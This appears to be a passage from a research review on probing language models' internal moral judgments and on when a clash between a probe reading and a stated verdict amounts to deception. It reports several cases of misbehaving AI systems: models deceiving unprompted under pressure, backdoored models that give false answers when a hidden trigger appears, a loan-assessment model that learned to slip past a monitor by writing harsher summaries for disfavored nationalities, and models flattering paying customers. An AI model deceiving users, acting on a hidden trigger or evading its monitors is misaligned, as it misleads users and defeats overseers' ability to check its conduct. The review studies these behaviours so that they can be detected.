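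In a separate test, requiring six OpenAI models to use a single ethical theory throughout the four steps lowered their accuracy from 61% to 53%, so switching theories is not necessarily a defect. A probe for ethical theories could therefore give different readings at different steps of a reasonable argument.

### One probe under two political personas

A single probe can also give conflicting readings. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained morality probes on Llama 3.1 8B and then changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation.

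Their dataset has 8,000 first-person actions in matched pairs, such as honestly telling a supervisor that you are sick and lying about it. The researchers trained three classifiers on these uncontroversial actions, with an empty system prompt:

- An ordinary linear probe used the whole hidden state.
- Another classifier used eight features from a sparse autoencoder.
- The last used the model's representations of words such as "virtuous" and "evil".

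All three were right on about 99% of held-out actions. Accuracy stayed high when the system prompt told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or conservative Republican.

The researchers then applied the same classifiers to 300 controversial actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. They expected liberals to endorse half of the actions and conservatives the other half. For the conservative half, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across classifiers from 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97% under the conservative one. The classifiers' weights were the same throughout, so the change came from the hidden states.

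With no persona, the classifiers rated nearly all the liberal actions acceptable. The conservative persona moved these toward "unacceptable".

The personas also changed how the model relates political and moral concepts. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on two scales computed from hidden states, one from conservative to liberal and one from bad to good. With no system prompt, the scales were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were closer to "good" (0.75), and under the conservative persona the relation reversed at about the same strength (0.79). Eight models changed in similar ways, and the changes resembled the differences between word representations trained on liberal and conservative media.

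A study that looks only for disagreements between probes and verdicts could miss this reversal. If switching personas reverses both the probe score and the verdict, the two still agree under each persona. A researcher could also accidentally create a disagreement by measuring the probe score with an empty system prompt and the verdict under a persona.

#### A moral reading or the coming answer

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, reversed an ethics reading without giving the model a political persona. They fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B to yes-or-no questions about ethics, then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of inverted answers. Within three exchanges, ethical answers scored on the unethical side and vice versa.

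The researchers suspect that the direction tracks the answer the model treats as the right one to give. That is normally the ethical answer, so the two match until someone asks the model to invert its answers.

The same explanation could apply to *Persona Perspectives*. Both personas would presumably condemn lying to a supervisor, so a probe that tracked the answer the model is about to give would stay accurate on ordinary actions. Its readout would change only where the personas give different answers.

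A researcher can include opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data so that the probe can't succeed by tracking the coming answer alone. Lampinen and colleagues did this for factual questions. In certain conversations, such as one in which the model discussed its own consciousness, the readings still reversed for questions about the conversation's subject but changed little for unrelated facts. They did not repeat this stricter test for ethics. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly cautions that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

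### Whose judgment a reading would match

The phrase "the model's internal judgment" suggests that a model has one judgment per case and that a good probe would find it. The phrase does little harm for ordinary actions such as lying to a supervisor, because the readings barely depend on the persona. For contested actions, it leaves out the choices that produced the reading. It would be more accurate to say that "a probe fitted to American, Canadian and British annotators' labels, read with no system prompt, gave 'unacceptable' a score of 0.9".

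The readings would also match different people:

| Reading | Human labels it should match | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense probe | What the ETHICS annotators and forum voters called clearly wrong | Tested on such labels |
| Deontology probe | Which excuses or duties the annotators found reasonable | Tested on such labels |
| Utilitarian probe | Which situation the annotators found more pleasant | Tested on such labels |
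| Morality probe, liberal persona | The views of American liberals | Not compared with people |
| Morality probe, conservative persona | The views of American conservatives | Not compared with people |
| Morality probe, no persona | Closer to liberals on contested actions | Not compared with people |

The last three rows are predictions. GPT-5-mini, a language model, predicted which side would endorse each controversial action, and AI systems also wrote and revised the ordinary actions. The 99% accuracy therefore measures agreement with model-generated labels, though people would probably agree with most of them.

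Testing the predictions requires survey answers from each group. Suppose 85% of conservatives and 20% of liberals call an action acceptable, and the probe gives 0.9 under the conservative persona and 0.1 under the liberal one. Each reading is within 0.1 of its own group's share. But in a sample with equal numbers of both groups, 52.5% call the action acceptable, and each reading is off by about 0.4. The average of the two readings, 0.5, is much closer.

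If the survey reported only the majority label, that label would be the conservative reading, by a margin of 2.5 percentage points. A small change in who answered would switch it to the liberal reading.

Some spread between readings is noise from fitting the probe. Before calling a signal mixed, a researcher should refit the same probe several times on resampled data and reword the case several times with the system prompt unchanged. If the scores range from 0.3 to 0.7 under these changes alone, a shift from 0.35 to 0.65 when a persona is added is weak evidence of a mixed signal.

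### Testing for heterogeneity on moral data

To find out whether the probe and the verdict have different strengths, a researcher divides the cases into types in advance and compares accuracy within each type. The following invented counts come from 800 cases on which people largely agree:

| Type of case | Probe matches | Verdict matches | Only probe matches | Only verdict matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
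| Lying (400) | 360 (90%) | 328 (82%) | 44 | 12 |
| Injury (400) | 320 (80%) | 348 (87%) | 16 | 44 |
| All (800) | 680 (85%) | 676 (84.5%) | 60 | 56 |

The two look equally good overall, but the probe leads by 8 points on lying and trails by 7 on injury, a 15-point difference in its advantage. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 10 to 20 points, which is good evidence that the probe's advantage depends on the type of case.

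The types should be about equally common in the probe's training data. Otherwise, the probe may do worse than the verdict on one type only because it doesn't transfer to that type. The researcher should also first adjust the verdict's cut-off using separate cases.

A researcher can also divide the cases by how much people agree, as *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* does, and score the contested ones with log loss instead of accuracy.

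Researchers can also test the probe and the verdict in combination. In the example, using the probe for lying cases and the verdict for injury cases would match 708 of the 800 labels (88.5%), compared with 85% for the probe alone. The weighted average that Liu and colleagues used for factual questions can do something similar if the researcher chooses a separate weight for each type of case.

Mixing the probe with the verdict may improve accuracy only because averaging reduces noise. To check this, the researcher can average the probe with a second probe fitted to different training cases, and average verdicts from several wordings of the question. If these combinations improve accuracy as much as mixing the probe with the verdict does, noise reduction is enough to explain the gain. If separate weights for lying and injury also do no better than a single weight on new cases, there is no evidence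 that the probe and the verdict are more accurate on different kinds of cases.

If a researcher tries enough ways of dividing the data, one will show a large difference by chance. To guard against this, the researcher can search for types on half of the cases, then test the same division and weights on the other half.

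## Verdicts and probes that confidently contradict each other

A model might be asked about a landlord who opens a tenant's letters to find out whether she plans to move. It could call this acceptable with a probability of 0.95, while a probe on the same prompt gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.95. Both readings are confident, but their disagreement doesn't by itself show that the model knows the act is wrong and is hiding it.

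Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deception" when the probe is right, but only to match the vocabulary of earlier papers. In a footnote, they say they take no position on what models intend to communicate. They call the pattern "necessary but insufficient" for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Such cases were rare on two of their three factual datasets.

Two conflicting readings alone don't meet philosophers' definitions of deception. Berger (2026) explains in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that, on the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver also takes to be false. Under a newer definition for AI systems, which doesn't require intentions, behavior is deceptive if it causes or sustains false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals.

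Both definitions require a false belief, and on a contested moral question nobody can show that a belief about right and wrong is false. The false belief would have to be about the model. The landlord might come to think that the model finds his conduct acceptable when it actually judges it wrong. To show that, a researcher has to rule out four more ordinary explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
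|---|---|---|
| The probe has learned its training labels | Negate and reword the cases | The score doesn't follow the meaning |
| The probe and the verdict answer different questions | Ask the model what most people would say, and probe for its own choice | The model expects people to condemn the act, but its own choice matches the verdict |
| The context has changed what the probe reads | Take both readings with and without the context | The probe score moves |
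| The output does not use the information | Alter the hidden state along the probe's direction | The model's answers move no more than under a random change |
| The model conceals a judgment | Vary what the listener knows and what is at stake | The verdict changes while the probe score stays the same |

Several of these can be true of the same case.

### The probe has learned its labels

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes for factual truth on LLaMA 30b, an early open-weight model. Probes trained on other subjects classified scientific statements with 81 to 83% accuracy. When they negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They also trained probes on all the affirmative statements plus 550 negated ones about companies, but these probes were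 only 53 to 60% accurate on the negated scientific statements.

More training on negations would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper problem. A probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth or falsity is settled. Their examples of statements too debatable to label include the claim that we are morally responsible for our choices. Among the statements researchers can label, the true ones are usually also commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detects any of these properties will look like it detects truth.

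The problem is harder to avoid with moral labels, because they record only what annotators said. A contradiction may therefore mean only that the model's verdict differs from the annotators'.

A probe can contradict the model's verdict even when the model has made only one judgment. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinion. Similarly, the model's hidden state might encode that the landlord owns the house, which might push the verdict toward "acceptable". If annotators usually condemned landlords who used ownership as an excuse, the probe would learn to count the same feature toward "unacceptable".

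Negating the sentence is an easy first test. A moral probe should give very different scores to "The landlord opened the tenant's letters" and "The landlord did not open the tenant's letters". If both get 0.95 for "unacceptable", the probe is probably responding to the topic rather than to what the landlord did.

### What people condemn and what the model endorses

A model can represent that most people condemn an act without judging the act wrong. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representational states by their standard of correctness, which is truth. "Most people would condemn the landlord" is true if most people would, but on most views of ethics that doesn't settle whether "the landlord acted wrongly" is true. On clear cases, the same labels fit both statements, so a probe trained on those labels can't distinguish them.

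The simplest test is to ask the model both questions in balanced forms. If it answers that most people would call the landlord's act wrong but that the act is acceptable, the probe and the verdict are both accurate, but they measure different things. The model's position may be unusual or objectionable, but the verdict doesn't misreport it.

The researcher can also check this with a probe for the model's own choices, like the ones Pradhan and colleagues built. If that probe also gives "unacceptable" in the conversation with the landlord, a difference between public opinion and the model's own choice can't explain the contradiction.

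### When the context changes the reading

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts what the model states elsewhere may be honest in its own context. They also doubt that a model told to play a deceptive character is trying to deceive anyone.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measures how much of this happens with factual claims. The researchers had models take on 15 historical personas, such as Darwin. They then applied truth probes to claims that the person's contemporaries accepted but that are false, for example that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. They induced the personas in several ways:

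- A system prompt described the character, or the prompt contained biographical facts in the first person.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- A longer procedure, character training, taught the model a written description of the character's outlook and then trained it on self-descriptions in that role.

The comparison case was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful data about one narrow subject (here, bad medical advice) makes it misaligned on many others.

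The probe scale runs from 0, the average score of false statements, to 1, the average score of true ones. The researchers also put a false claim in the model's mouth and challenged it, and they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
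| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern outdated beliefs. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them. These statements are the closest in the study to moral claims.

Ordinary role-play changed what the model said but hardly changed the probe readings, and the model often retracted a claim while staying in character. A contradiction between a truth probe and a statement made in a role is therefore weak evidence of deception. Emergent misalignment moved the statements and the readings in the same direction, so a model that came to endorse atrocities could show less contradiction than one that only played a villain.

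Moral probes may behave differently, since political personas reversed these probes' readings on controversial actions. Where the hidden state is measured may also matter. The role-play study measured it at the end of a statement in the user's message, where the model wasn't about to give its own verdict.

For the landlord's case, the researcher takes both readings in the original conversation and in a neutral one, using the same token each time. If only the verdict changes, the context affected the output. If both change together, the original readings probably came from different contexts. The researcher can also challenge the verdict, though this is a rougher check. In the role-play study, the model defended about 27% of claims with a fairly high probe score (one standard deviation above average) and about 7% of claims with a fairly low score.

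### Information that the verdict does not use

*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives the clearest example from moral judgment of information that a probe can read but the model's answer doesn't use. It compares two versions of the small model Gemma-3-4B, one trained only to continue text and one that was also instruction-tuned.

The researchers used 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each event had a version sympathetic to the person acting, a version condemning them and an abstract version. After each version, they asked the model for a yes-or-no judgment of the actions and subtracted its logit, or raw score, for "No" from its logit for "Yes". They also trained a probe to distinguish the sympathetic versions from the condemning ones, and tested it only on events it had not seen.

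| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift toward "Yes" under sympathetic framing | 0.04 logits | 12.18 logits |
| Events with a shift toward "Yes" | 51% | 83% |

A shift of 0.04 logits would move an even split between "Yes" and "No" to about 51 to 49. In the instruction-tuned model, the condemning versions scored about −12 on average, a nearly certain "No", and the sympathetic ones averaged 0.10, close to an even split.

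#### How the researchers traced the route

The difference between the two models is visible in the geometry of their hidden states. One direction separates the two framings, and another raises "Yes" relative to "No". In the pretrained model these directions are almost perpendicular, at about 87 degrees, so changing the framing hardly affects the answer. In the instruction-tuned model the angle narrows to about 72 degrees at layer 25 of 34.

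Konrad and colleagues then intervened on the instruction-tuned model in three ways. First they used activation patching, copying the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from a run on one version of an event into a run on the other. Copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one transferred 89% of the difference in the verdict. Copying in the other direction transferred only 52%, perhaps because this model leans toward condemning the acts anyway.

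Next they looked for the attention heads that contributed most to the shift toward "Yes" under sympathetic framing. Replacing the output of the top ten with its average over all the texts reduced the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04 logits. Doing the same to ten random heads gave an average shift of 12.41 logits.

Finally, they removed four dimensions of the hidden state that carried the framing, after excluding anything that already pointed toward "Yes" or "No". At layer 20, this reduced the shift by 82%, compared with at most 23% for random sets of four dimensions. The framing therefore affects the verdict through information that is separate from the verdict at that layer.

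All ten instruction-tuned models in the study, from three families, showed a shift of 3.6 to 17.75 logits. But the study compared only one of them with its pretrained version.

#### What the result means for moral judgments

The probe in this study detects framing, not right and wrong, so the result doesn't show that the pretrained model had a moral judgment it didn't state. Framing is also easy to detect from word choice, and the probe reached at least 85% accuracy at every layer, including the earliest.

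The pretrained model may not have been answering the question. One could check this by testing whether its preference for "Yes" or "No" changes between plainly right and plainly wrong acts. Alizadeh and colleagues found that pretrained models can produce moral labels that match people's when they label many cases together, so a better prompt might have drawn out a judgment that the framing did affect.

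Taking the slant of a description into account wouldn't necessarily improve the verdict. Every version describes the same event, so a good judge might ignore the slant. When a probe detects information that doesn't affect the verdict, researchers still have to ask whether it should.

#### Observing activity is not enough

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were active on 54 moral prompts but did not intervene on those neurons. About 5% of the recorded neurons had ethics-related descriptions. The most active of these typically ranked third by activation on trolley problems, compared with ninth on other dilemmas and role-play prompts. Neither the number of these neurons nor their rank shows how much they contribute to the verdict.

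An intervention also has to come early enough, because altering a moral reading after the verdict has formed may change nothing, even if the verdict depended on that reading earlier. Liga and colleagues decoded intermediate layers as if they were the last one, to see when the models came to prefer the better version in each pair. In the Llama and Qwen models, this preference reached half its final strength between 60 and 90% of the way through the layers.

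### Concealment and its imitations

A judgment that a model conceals can look like information it doesn't use. A model that always tells the landlord what he wants to hear would call his conduct acceptable whatever it judged, so changing the judgment inside the model might not change the verdict. Any effect would have to appear elsewhere, for example in what the model tells the tenant.

Misleading behavior can also result from a reflex. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's camouflage misleads predators without the insect doing anything, and an opossum plays dead as an instinctive response to a threat. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for behavior of this kind.

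Smith and colleagues' example of a model trained to assess loan applications shows how hard the distinction can be. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to summarize applications from the disfavored groups in more critical language. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. They recommend changing the scenario slightly to alter what the model would believe, then checking whether its behavior changes accordingly.

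#### Deception, error and open misconduct

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) offers the most careful rule for distinguishing deception from behavior that resembles it. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read each question with the studied model's reasoning and answer, and counted the response as deceptive only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead someone. Factual errors did not count, nor did openly choosing an unethical option or considering a deceptive plan and rejecting it. The classifications agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect).

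By this rule, a model that openly advises the landlord to read the letters gives bad advice but deceives nobody. Moral research that counts every unethical verdict as deceptive will therefore greatly overstate how often models deceive.

The researchers also asked the models under study for two ratings of each answer, both from 0 to 1. Belief, b, is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, and commitment, c, is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. The gap between them is

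Γ = c − b

An answer with a commitment of 0.7 and a belief of 0.2 has a gap of 0.5.

On 100 ethically charged choices, the three main models almost never deceived unless a prompt told them to answer falsely. On 300 other scenarios with conflicting motives and outside pressure, Qwen3-32B deceived in 47% of its responses and GLM-4.7-Flash in 57%, without any such instruction. The two models' average commitment was higher than their average belief in these deceptive responses, but slightly lower in the rest.

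On the ethical choices, prompting Qwen to give a false answer with the highest confidence it could justify raised its commitment to deceptive answers from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief stayed below 0.1. A firm tone is therefore poor evidence that a model believes its verdict.

Asad and colleagues then showed each answer to the same model in a new conversation, without the original instructions. When the models had deceived unprompted, they gave those answers belief scores of 0.16 to 0.56, and non-deceptive answers 0.77 to 0.81. A researcher can test the landlord's case the same way, by showing the model its verdict in a new conversation and asking whether it is correct.

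These ratings are also model outputs, so they don't reveal an internal belief. Asking whether an answer is "factually correct" also makes less sense for a moral verdict. Training can also make the method fail. Two models with a hidden trigger, such as a woman's name in the message, gave false answers whenever it appeared and rated their belief in them at 0.84 and 0.87 on average, behaving as if the answers were true.

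The study also used probes, which distinguished deceptive responses from others with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96, but the researchers found no evidence that this signal was active while the model generated its answers.

#### Deception without a contradiction

A model can deceive someone with a true statement, so deception does not require a confident contradiction. Berger tested truth probes on misleading replies of this kind. For example, one reply to a question about which industry the chip company Broadcom works in was that it "originally manufactured LEDs". Probes on three small models flagged 79 to 84% of lies but only 47 to 57% of misleading replies, and wrongly flagged 18 to 28% of honest ones. Probes trained and tested on short dialogues caught more of the misleading replies, between 64 and 83%.

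If the landlord asks whether he did anything wrong, the model could reply that his lease allows him to enter the building. This may be true, but it implies that he did nothing wrong without saying so. A study that compares probe scores with explicit verdicts would count the reply as a hedge and miss the attempt to mislead.

### Whether a probe can read a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann's objection applies even to an accurate probe. They adopt three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent something: the pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. The forecasts based on the uncle's advice fail the second condition because the uncle buys stocks using his own predictions, not those forecasts. A probe score can fail the same condition, because the model may not use what the probe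 measures.

Levinstein and Herrmann object to the method but don't conclude that models lack beliefs. Skeptics argue that a system trained to predict the next word has no use for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the goal of training doesn't determine how a model achieves it, just as evolution favored reproduction and still produced people who often track the truth. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly reject the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do. *Are language models rational?* argues more briefly that models seem to know things, such as the capital of France, and that knowledge is a kind of belief. But none of these arguments shows that a particular probe has found a belief.

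Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer their own earlier objection more directly, with four standards that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to moral probes, using the results that Xu and colleagues obtained with ETHICS:

| Standard | What a moral probe would have to show | Result for the ETHICS probes |
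|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It matches the labels on settled cases | 84 to 95% for two of the probes |
| Coherence | Its score survives rewording and reverses under negation | Weak correlation after rewording |
| Uniformity | It works on new kinds of case | One probe fell to chance on justice cases |
| Use | Altering what it reads changes the model's judgments appropriately | Steering did not improve ethical accuracy |

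These probes do well only on accuracy, the standard researchers check most often. Accuracy alone doesn't justify trusting a probe on contested questions. Herrmann and Levinstein would leave claims such as "humans have free will" out of any accuracy test, because nobody can say which answer is correct. A probe that is accurate on theft and cruelty supports a conclusion about assisted dying only if it also meets the other standards.

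Another reply is to use "belief" as shorthand. The role-play researchers use it for a combination of probe scores and behavior under challenge, without claiming that a model literally believes anything. This makes claims about belief easier to test, but "deception" then also becomes shorthand for a verdict that differs from those measurements.

### Evidence that would justify "deception"

For a moral verdict, the word would need support from several measurements at once. Suppose the landlord uses an app whose instructions tell the model that satisfied landlords renew their subscriptions, and the model calls his conduct acceptable. A good case for deception would establish the following:

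- **The model has a judgment.** In neutral conversations, it calls the act wrong in every balanced question form. A probe for its own choices agrees and meets the standards for coherence, uniformity and use.
- **The judgment persists.** The probe still gives "unacceptable" in the landlord's conversation, at the token where the model is about to answer "acceptable".
- **The judgment affects what the model does.** Altering the reading changes its reasoning, or its advice to the tenant, more than a random change of the same size does.
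- **The verdict depends on what the landlord will believe.** The model drops the favorable verdict when he already knows its real judgment, or when his approval no longer matters. It does the same in unfamiliar scenarios that its training is unlikely to have covered.

Written reasoning that includes a plan to mislead the landlord would also be strong evidence. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on such reasoning sound for the models they discuss, but warn that these labels may not be a complete solution for future models.

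The hardest part to establish is that the model's praise depends on what the landlord believes. Without that dependence, a simpler description fits. Training may have taught the model to approve of whatever paying customers do. It would then praise the landlord even after he had read its real opinion. That would be flattery, which developers can measure and reduce using the model's answers alone.
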